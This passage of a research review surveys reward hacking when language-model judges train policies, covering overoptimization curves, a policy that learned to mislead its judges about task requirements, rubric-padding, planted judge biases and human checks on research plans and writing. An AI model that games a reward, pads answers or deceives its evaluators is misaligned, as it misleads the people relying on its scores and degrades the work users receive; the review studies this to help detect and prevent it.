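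Trivia is an extreme case, because knowing one country's capital doesn't help with another's, whereas a method learned on one mathematics problem may solve the next. Kenton and colleagues' policy got better at new problems before it began to hack. Yue and Vance used a fairly strong penalty to keep policies close to the starting model. They did not establish whether blind spots spread the same way in open-ended writing.

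### Mathematics as a stand-in for open-ended work

Many of the tricks in these experiments don't depend on mathematics, so a judge swayed by a confident tone or a fake reviewer's comment could make the same mistake with an essay or a business plan. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts it. The mathematics experiments fit that view, but their judges were all much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. In Yue and Vance's trivia runs, policies kept answering with former capitals even when the judge was the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

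Mathematics is in some respects easier to judge than open-ended work, because a capable judge can work out the answer itself. Zhou's most effective remedy depends on this, and a judge can't do the same for a novel or a question of policy. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones where no objective answer exists. If so, hacking might begin earlier on such tasks and be harder to notice.

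In other respects, mathematics is an unusually strict test. A convincing solution is marked wrong if its final answer is wrong, even if the only mistake is in the last sum, whereas an essay with one weak paragraph can still be good. Being engaging is also part of what makes a story good, so some of what a policy does to please a judge may improve fiction, though it would add nothing to a proof. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was, so if it found a flaw, it still had to work out the answer itself. A critic of an essay can often point to a bad passage without knowing how the whole should read. For these reasons, quality might keep rising for longer on creative tasks than accuracy did in mathematics, although none of these experiments measured that.

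Analytic work is probably closer to mathematics than fiction is. A dose in a medical answer is right or wrong, and a research plan may use a statistical test that doesn't suit the data. A fluent answer with one such error resembles the wrong sums that Wang's judges accepted. But a research plan also depends on judgments about what is worth studying, which a problem with a single correct answer doesn't require. Accuracy on such problems also can't show whether a policy's writing has become repetitive, because every correct solution reaches the same answer.

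The figures of 72.6% and 77.3% therefore can't be applied to writing or research. Experiments in mathematics do show that reward can rise while quality falls, and they let researchers test remedies before using them where nobody can check the result. For tasks without correct answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. Zhou's findings are a reason for caution, since a judge 3.5 times the policy's size still accepted 77% of the policy's wrong answers.

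## Experiments that check the training judge against stronger judges

Most open-ended tasks have no correct answers to hold out for checking the training judge, so researchers track its scores alongside those of a stronger reference judge. If the reference judge's score falls while the training judge's score keeps rising, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge. If both scores rise, the policy has probably improved, unless it has learned to mislead both judges.

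### The original experiments

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper that used one reward model to check policies trained on another. Its results are now dated because it used GPT-3 models and reward models that output only a number. Later researchers still use the design and compare their curves with the original ones.

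Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the small models' scores and tracked the large model's score, which rose, peaked and fell. This formula fitted the curve well:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

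R is the gain in the large model's score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the gain erodes. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and has fallen back to zero by d = 12.2. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.3, the gain peaks at 3.1 when d is 10.3.

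In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the small reward model, while β fell steadily as the model grew. Larger reward models therefore gave later and higher peaks, but the formula still has a peak for any positive β. Policy size mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

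Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers without any training. The curve for this method was R(d) = d × (α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β).

Random errors alone could not have produced these declines. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, true quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, on which its errors become systematic.

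Later work extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They derive a limit of roughly this form:

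attainable gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches about log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained small ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gains followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, so their law does not account for anything a policy might discover during training.

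Gao and colleagues had warned about such discoveries. Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they thought their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, repeated the design in 2026 with much more capable models. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, in a style learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. They then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

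All the judges that scored without reasoning led to reward hacking. Most policies trained against them eventually received the top score of 9 from the training judge on new prompts, while their scores from the reference judge dropped. With larger judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they declined even with the largest. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the decline either, at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried. Giving the largest judge rubrics written by the reference judge made its scores more accurate, but policies trained against it still hacked it.

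The reasoning judges with four and eight billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The reference judge's score now rose along with the training judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Based on these scores alone, the policies appeared to be getting much better.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy consistently wrote text that misled the judge about what the task required and how well the answer met those requirements, instead of doing what the user wanted. The judges' instructions already told them to mark down answers designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues added warnings about this particular strategy, but it still misled the reference judge.

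The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares two answers instead of scoring one. On the creative-writing part, the eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, meaning that GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about nine times in ten. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 85.2%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics. But another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts and 90.8% on creative writing, also by deceiving the judge.

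Testing claim 1, that a policy improves on new prompts, requires more than unseen prompts and a scorer other than the training judge. Liu and colleagues' policy scored well under those conditions without improving, because its skill at deception carried over to the new prompts and the new judge. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of quality until somebody has read the answers.

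The result may not hold for every policy or every judge. Policies based on the two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have.

Liu and colleagues found that policies scored high with the reference judge only when the training judge had learned from examples of the reference judge's written reasoning. When they trained judges to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without those examples, the policies hacked the training judge and their scores from the reference judge fell. Those scores were also lower when the training judge's reasoning was short. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed supervision makes a judge more effective. Such supervision may also pass on the mistakes of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, in which case a policy that learns to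 fool the training judge will probably fool the reference judge too.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgment into separate verdicts, so researchers can check which verdicts are wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics from the RubricHub collection. Training with RubricHub rubrics has produced some of the largest reported gains on HealthBench.

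Some runs used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the others used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both to train their policies and to grade them. The reference for checking both judges was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each domain.

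Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly marks 100 equally weighted criteria as met and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the share is 39%.

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged most of what the policy was newly rewarded for to be absent. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better under the weak judge. Their share in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

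HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned, followed the same pattern. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at the end.

The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. For instance, a judge might accept general advice about side effects when the criterion named a specific one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong judge, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

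#### A warning sign that needs no second judge

A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and then calculated how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

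The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to do without the rubric what it would do with it. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. When the weak judge was used for training, its score didn't help locate that peak, because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

This measure compares the policy only with its own rubric-guided answers, so it cannot detect a fault in the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the answers had become worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

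### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues found this second problem when they had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it wasn't. The reversal must come from what the graders were told to look for, since the graders were the same in both comparisons.

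The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales without using the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Overall quality fell by about one point, and the answers became 2.8 times as long.

Overall quality fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.3 points with the weak judge and by about one point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 points with the weak judge and 0.3 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons against the model it started from.

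Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the rubrics distribute their weight. They had a language model classify nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% goes to criteria that reward being correct or leaving something out. The imbalance is hard to avoid, because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should mention but not every false or irrelevant statement an answer might contain.

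Under such a rubric, a longer answer has more chances to earn credit and little risk of losing it. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The number of incorrect claims rose as the answers grew longer.

This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the policy with a different balance of criteria. Li and colleagues had earlier added penalties for errors to RubricHub's rubrics, and their HealthBench score fell. But that is weak evidence against penalties, because 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also for including content. For the same reason, a large gain on HealthBench does not rule out the kind of loss the panel found.

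The size of the reversal also depends on the graders' instructions. The graders without a rubric had to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions favour the original model's shorter answers, and different ones might have produced a figure well below 78.4%. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, but it also rests on the panel's opinion and a single training run.

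### Changing which criteria count

A fixed rubric rewards the same criteria at every training step, and many criteria, such as "well organised", recur across thousands of prompts. A policy that learns a shortcut for meeting one of these criteria earns the reward on almost every prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They scored all the answers to a given prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable.

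One study trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and scientific prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy on a different set of questions. Claude was used only for these checks because it costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Without dropout, Claude's score for the eight-billion-parameter medical policy on the hard part of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The science policy fell much further on ResearchQA, from 67.5% to about 46%.

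| Eight-billion-parameter policy | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The scores come from the reference judge, and the late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the peak score, so its main benefit is that stopping training at the wrong step does less harm. In science, the policies with dropout still fell 16 to 18 points from their peaks, compared with 21.5 without it. The smallest medical policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained nothing from dropping half the criteria.

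Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which improved the late scores further. Other researchers rewrite the rubric during training instead of sampling from it.

### Planting a known bias

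In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, and it is hard to tell which of them a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this with a test environment called CHERRL, in which they add one bias of their own choosing. A judge first scores the answer normally. A second judge looks for a particular feature, and the reward goes up by a fixed bonus if the feature is present:

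reward = normal score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a set format. Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter policy with each feature, once on instruction-following prompts and once on medical prompts. In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its normal score stalled or fell. In the other two, the feature probably appeared too rarely in the policy's answers to be rewarded often.

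The hacking began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps and compared how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers, using an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in poor answers

A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in good and poor answers. On the instruction-following prompts, self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so if 10% of poor answers contained self-praise, about 5.6% of good ones would. The policy took 478 steps to exploit the bias towards self-praise. The favoured words had a ratio of 1.09, and the policy exploited them by step 116. Across the six settings, hacking tended to start earlier when the ratio was higher, but six cases are too few to establish a rule.

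If the pattern holds, a policy first learns to exploit the judge biases that correlate with good work. Thorough medical answers tend to be long, so if a judge favours length, longer answers score higher from the start, when the bias still looks like a preference for thoroughness. A developer watching the early answers would see real improvement and the beginnings of reward hacking at the same time.

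Other benchmarks did not reliably reveal the damage. After training on the instruction-following prompts, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, while a policy trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share some of the preferences that the hacked policies had learned to satisfy, though the two-point difference could also be due to chance.

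CHERRL's normal score comes from a language model with its own biases, so it can't be treated as ground truth. The planted bonus is also larger and cleaner than most natural biases. The experiments show how a policy finds a bias of known size, but they don't measure how many such biases an ordinary judge has.

### Which properties of a judge help in training

Liu and colleagues' results cast doubt on the usual way a developer would choose a training judge, which is to test several on fixed answers and pick the most accurate. Their 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more closely than their four-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the reference judge's score fell in training with the larger judge and rose with the smaller one.

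*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the 2026 paper that compared ratings with true-or-false verdicts, examined the question more systematically. Zhang and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy, whether its written critique supported its verdict, and whether the verdict stayed the same when they repeated the question or changed how strict the judge should be. They then trained policies and had gpt-oss-120b grade them.

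Policies trained on ratings were usually better than those trained on true-or-false verdicts, but accuracy did not explain the difference. Ratings produced fewer ties, and in seven of eight settings they were also steadier, although they matched the judge's critique less often. Steadier ratings probably help because less of the difference between two answers' scores is noise.

Asking the judge to check a whole rubric in one call, instead of checking each criterion separately, saves money, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, usually produced more ties, and led to a worse policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also became more lenient when it saw all the criteria together, especially on those near the start and middle of the list. Because accuracy and ties got worse together, the experiment cannot separate their effects on the policy.

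Zhang and colleagues also used their judges to pick the best of several answers from an unchanged policy. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with forty, with no sign of a decline. This does not show that the judges are safe to train on. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, puts the best of forty answers only 2.7 nats from the starting model, and training can move a policy much further. The test therefore doesn't cover the unusual answers that a policy may produce after hundreds of training steps.

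### Blind spots that both judges share

Each judge's score is the true quality plus that judge's error, so the difference between the two scores depends only on their errors:

training score − reference score = training judge's error − reference judge's error

Suppose training lowers a policy's true quality from 60 to 50. If both judges overrate it by 5 points at the start and by 25 at the end, both scores rise from 65 to 75 and the difference between them stays at zero. Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy is a real example.

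A fixed bias does less harm. As Yang and colleagues point out in *Rubric Dropout*, a reference judge that always scores five points too high shifts its whole curve upwards but cannot make it fall while the training judge's curve rises. When the two curves separate, at least one judge's error must be changing as the policy changes. The usual explanation is that the policy is hacking the training judge, since it trains only on that judge's score. When the curves stay together, the errors may be small or may be growing at the same rate.

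Using a panel of models from several companies reduces this risk by an unknown amount. On the untrained policy's answers, each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95% of criteria. Medical and science experts marked a separate set of answers, and the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with them, on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80, so the panel's members agreed with the experts about as closely as the judge they were checking did. These results suggest that the models agree with one another more than with the experts, although the two comparisons used different measures and different answers.

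Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as an error only if all three panel members reject it, so the real share of bad credits could be higher than 65%. Their method also can't detect mistakes that all three members share. The panel might, for example, accept an outdated treatment that all its members learned from the same textbooks, or favour a style of prose that readers find tiresome.

Shared blind spots can also hide progress. If a policy wrote a research plan whose merit neither judge could recognise, both would score it too low, and training would discourage similar plans. A flat or falling reference score could then mean that the policy's work had become too good for the reference judge to recognise. None of these experiments found such a case, and the declines they report came with visible faults such as padding and false claims. But an experiment that treats a stronger model's scores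 as the truth cannot detect work whose merit that model fails to recognise.

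## Comparisons with human readers and experts

LLM judges can all rate a policy as improved when no human reader would notice a difference. People can check for this by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which are which. Such comparisons are rare because they take a lot of expert time. One study of research plans needed 225 hours of work for 300 judgments, while an LLM judge can score hundreds of thousands of answers in a single training run.

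Cost limits most human studies to one trained model, tested once at the end of a project. Experts also disagree with one another. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked up news articles for "slop", a common name for bland or padded machine-written text, and differed on whether an article was slop.

A confident style can persuade both people and LLM judges, but researchers dispute whether training on human feedback teaches models to exploit this. The LessWrong post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* describes an attempt to reproduce a study that reported this effect. One of the original researchers defends the study's set-up as realistic, while a commenter on the post replies that the study shows only how faulty training might mislead people. Either way, a reader's preference is better evidence of how an answer reads than of whether its claims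 are true.

### Research plans before and after training

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research and then asked experts whether its plans had improved. Research plans can't be checked against an answer key, and the only real test is to carry them out, which can take months.

The training data came from published papers. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and picked out up to three insights that were new to it. For each insight, it wrote a research goal, a reference solution and 15 criteria for a good plan. The goal describes the problem the researchers faced before they had the insight. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut the criteria to ten and kept the best candidate from each paper. One goal asks for an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its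 criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements that are not in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

The policy was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and a frozen copy of the same model served as the judge. Only the judge saw the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke. The guidelines forbid vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless expense, among other things. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Any plan longer than 750 words lost a full point, so the policy could not earn more by writing longer plans.

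Although the model graded itself, the knowledge behind the grades came from the papers. Llama-4-Maverick's own plans for machine-learning goals met about 10% of the criteria, compared with 26% for the policy before training. It could still write useful criteria for the stronger model because it had access to the finished papers.

In the human study, 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals. The goals came from highly rated recent conference papers that were not in the training set. Three experts had 45 minutes to judge each pair of plans. During a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model, so they added instructions hidden in white text to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

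The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments, with a margin of about five points either way. Its average score was 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3, on a scale where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. Their answers to more specific questions were less uniform:

| Which plan... | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
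| would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| proposes sounder experiments? | 72.5% |
| is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence for claim 1, that a policy improves on new prompts of the kind it trained on. It includes the before-and-after comparison that most benchmark studies lack, and the word limit rules out extra length as the explanation for the improvement.

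The low figure for feasibility suggests a flaw in the training judge. During training, the judge's scores for cost and effort improved, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used as a reference judge, rated the plans as increasingly inefficient. The experts agreed with Claude, even though they liked the plans better overall, so the judge's flaw had evidently affected the plans.

The experts agreed much less about individual plans. All three chose the same plan on only 33 of the 100 goals: the trained model's on 31 and the original's on two. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan on every goal, all three would have chosen it on about 34 goals (0.7³) and the original's on about three (0.3³), which is close to the actual split. However, GPT-5 predicted the majority's choice on 75% of goals, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, well above chance,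 so the experts' choices were not purely random.

The first limitation Goel and colleagues list is that nobody carried out the plans. The experts were therefore predicting which plan would lead to better results. A plan that anticipates a reviewer's objections may look stronger on paper but still fail for reasons that only show up in the laboratory.

The experts also saw plans from only one point in training, step 100, which Goel and colleagues chose using Claude's scores. From about step 120, the judge's scores kept rising while Claude's stopped improving on some guidelines, and the plans gained superfluous detail. The 70% therefore describes what self-grading can achieve when a stronger model's scores are used to decide when to stop. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use, and Goel and colleagues say that these developers would need human experts for this step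 too.

Claude judged that a four-billion-parameter policy's plans initially met 12% of the criteria. Training the policy with a judge of its own size raised this to 22%, and training for twice as long with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave 23%. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model had a larger effect, raising the score to 30%. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the reference solutions cut the score to 3%, because the model copied their style and began to ignore explicit requirements.

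Goel and colleagues suggest that their training draws out planning ability the model already had, which would make the improvement a form of sharpening. They say that teaching new planning skills may require better learning algorithms.

### Transfer from one research field to another

Goel and colleagues also trained separate policies on medical papers and on recent preprints in eight subjects, from physics to economics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then graded each policy on all three sets of goals. The table gives the percentage of criteria met, averaged over the three judges.

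| Policy | Machine-learning goals | Preprint goals | Medical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.6 | 27.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained on machine-learning papers | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Trained on medical papers | 29.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 |

On machine-learning goals, training on medical papers produced about 70% of the gain that training on machine-learning papers did. On preprint goals, the policy trained on medical papers beat the one trained on preprints, which scored 30.6. Goel and colleagues think this may be because preprints, which have not passed peer review, make poorer training material. In the other direction, training on machine-learning papers raised the medical score by only 1.6 points, and Gemini's scores showed no improvement.

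These are among the strongest results for claim 2, that a policy improves on kinds of task its training never covered. The subject changed completely, and so did the criteria, since each goal has its own. But every test asked for a research plan of up to 750 words, and the judges applied the same seven guidelines across fields. A policy that had learned to justify its choices and specify its methods would do better in every field. Goel and colleagues interpret the transfer similarly, suggesting that the policy learned what is generally desirable in a research plan. They did not test whether the same training would improve medical advice or essays.

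A bigger weakness is that the experts judged only machine-learning plans. For the other fields, Goel and colleagues had the three models compare plans using instructions like the experts', without the rubrics. Each policy faced its own untrained version on goals from its own field:

| Judge | Medical: trained plan preferred | Preprints: trained plan preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 65% |
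| GPT-5 | 61% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 29% |

Claude preferred the untrained model by a wide margin, although the rubric scores it gave the medical policy had risen from 38.8 to 43.5. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel similarly reversed its preference when it judged without the rubric. Claude may be an outlier, since on machine-learning plans it agreed with the experts' majority on only half of the goals, while GPT-5 and Gemini agreed on about three-quarters. Its preference therefore deserves less weight, but medical experts will have to determine which grader was right about the medical plans. Until they do, the evidence for transfer depends on rubric scores that one of the three graders contradicts when it compares whole plans.

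### Rubrics corrected against expert writing

Human writing can also be used to check the judge before training begins. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that researchers at Meta did this in September 2026. They removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of roughly the same length. LLM judges then compared the replacement with the original, in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

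Rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task in the usual way, the machine-written section scored higher than the authors' own every time. The criteria rewarded breadth and fluency and tended to penalise authors for deliberate omissions. RubricHub's rubrics have a similar bias, with about 90% of their weight on including content.

These figures measure the judges' errors only if the originals were better, and Meta's method depends on that assumption. Authors usually understand their own work better than a model does, but many published introductions are badly written, so some of the judges' preferences may have been sound.

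To correct the rubrics, the researchers revised the instructions for writing them until the experts' passages outscored the model's. They then trained a policy on the new rubrics, looked for weaknesses in the improved policy's writing and repeated the process. In a small preliminary check, they used 52 sections from 13 papers, holding out five of the papers for validation. On the held-out papers, the human sections scored 4.2 points below the machine-written ones at first and 2.76 points above them after seven rounds of revision.

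The policy, Qwen3.5-27B, trained on 2,243 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as judge. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where human writing scores 10. After two rounds of training, the best policy for paper sections scored 9.6 on the least favourable of three corrected rubrics. For stories, the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the best frontier model's 6.8. For Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta's researchers attribute the poor Wikipedia result partly to the training judge.

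Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced on social media that they had solved the slop problem. The human evidence for this is 38 blind judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers, and they preferred the trained policy's version to the untrained policy's 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained policy's version 19 times.

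These results are unlikely to be due to luck. If the two versions were equally good, the trained one would win 16–2 or better about once in 1,500 attempts, and 19–1 or better about once in 50,000. But 38 judgments are too few to tell how large the improvement is. The true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 99% for paper sections and from 75% to nearly 100% for stories, and these ranges would be wider if several judgments came from the same person.

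The choice of raters also matters. Researchers know what the introduction to their own paper needs to do, so they are well placed to spot a bad one. But raters who have spent months developing a policy may recognise its style in a blind test.

All 38 judgments compared the trained policy with its untrained version. None compared it with an expert's original or a frontier model's text. The judgments support the claim that this training made a model write better papers and stories. The stronger claim, that its writing is nearly as good as an expert's, depends entirely on GPT-5.6's scores on the corrected rubrics, and Meta's researchers acknowledge that those rubrics may still favour their own model.

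The method may also stop working once a policy writes better than the experts, because it treats any rubric that ranks the model's passage above the expert's as faulty. If the model's passage were better, the correction would remove a sound criterion. The procedure can therefore lead a policy towards the experts' level more easily than beyond it. This matters little for now, because the trained policies score below human writing.

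### How well judges predict human taste

Researchers can also measure a judge's agreement with people without training a policy. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) did this for fiction, using readers' votes on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story readers preferred in 73% of pairs. Reward models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%, so learning from readers evidently helped, but only slightly.

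*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) found that most off-the-shelf judges barely beat random guessing when assessing writing quality. The researchers trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of machine-written passages, treating each edited version as better than its draft, and it reached 74% accuracy. When it chose among several revisions of a draft, nine experienced writers preferred its choice 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the difference in its scores was large. The reward model only selected finished texts in that test, so the result does not show how accurate it would remain if a policy were trained to maximise its scores.

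These two sets of results may differ because the judges compared different kinds of text. LitBench compares Reddit stories with each other, so a judge's bias toward machine-written prose is unlikely to mislead it. The same bias would cause many errors on a test that compares machine-written passages with professionals' versions, as it apparently did with Meta's paper sections.

Judging research ideas seems to be harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

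Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only scores that a researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. The final benchmark also requires the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. Other researchers agree with the preferred answer on its 92 pairs of proposals an estimated 77% of the time. The researchers looked for cases where people agree because the right answer is unclear where they disagree, according to Anthropic's blog post on the benchmark.

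The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right, and most of the others were indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, but longer reasoning did not consistently help other models. Models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, also scored within the range of chance.

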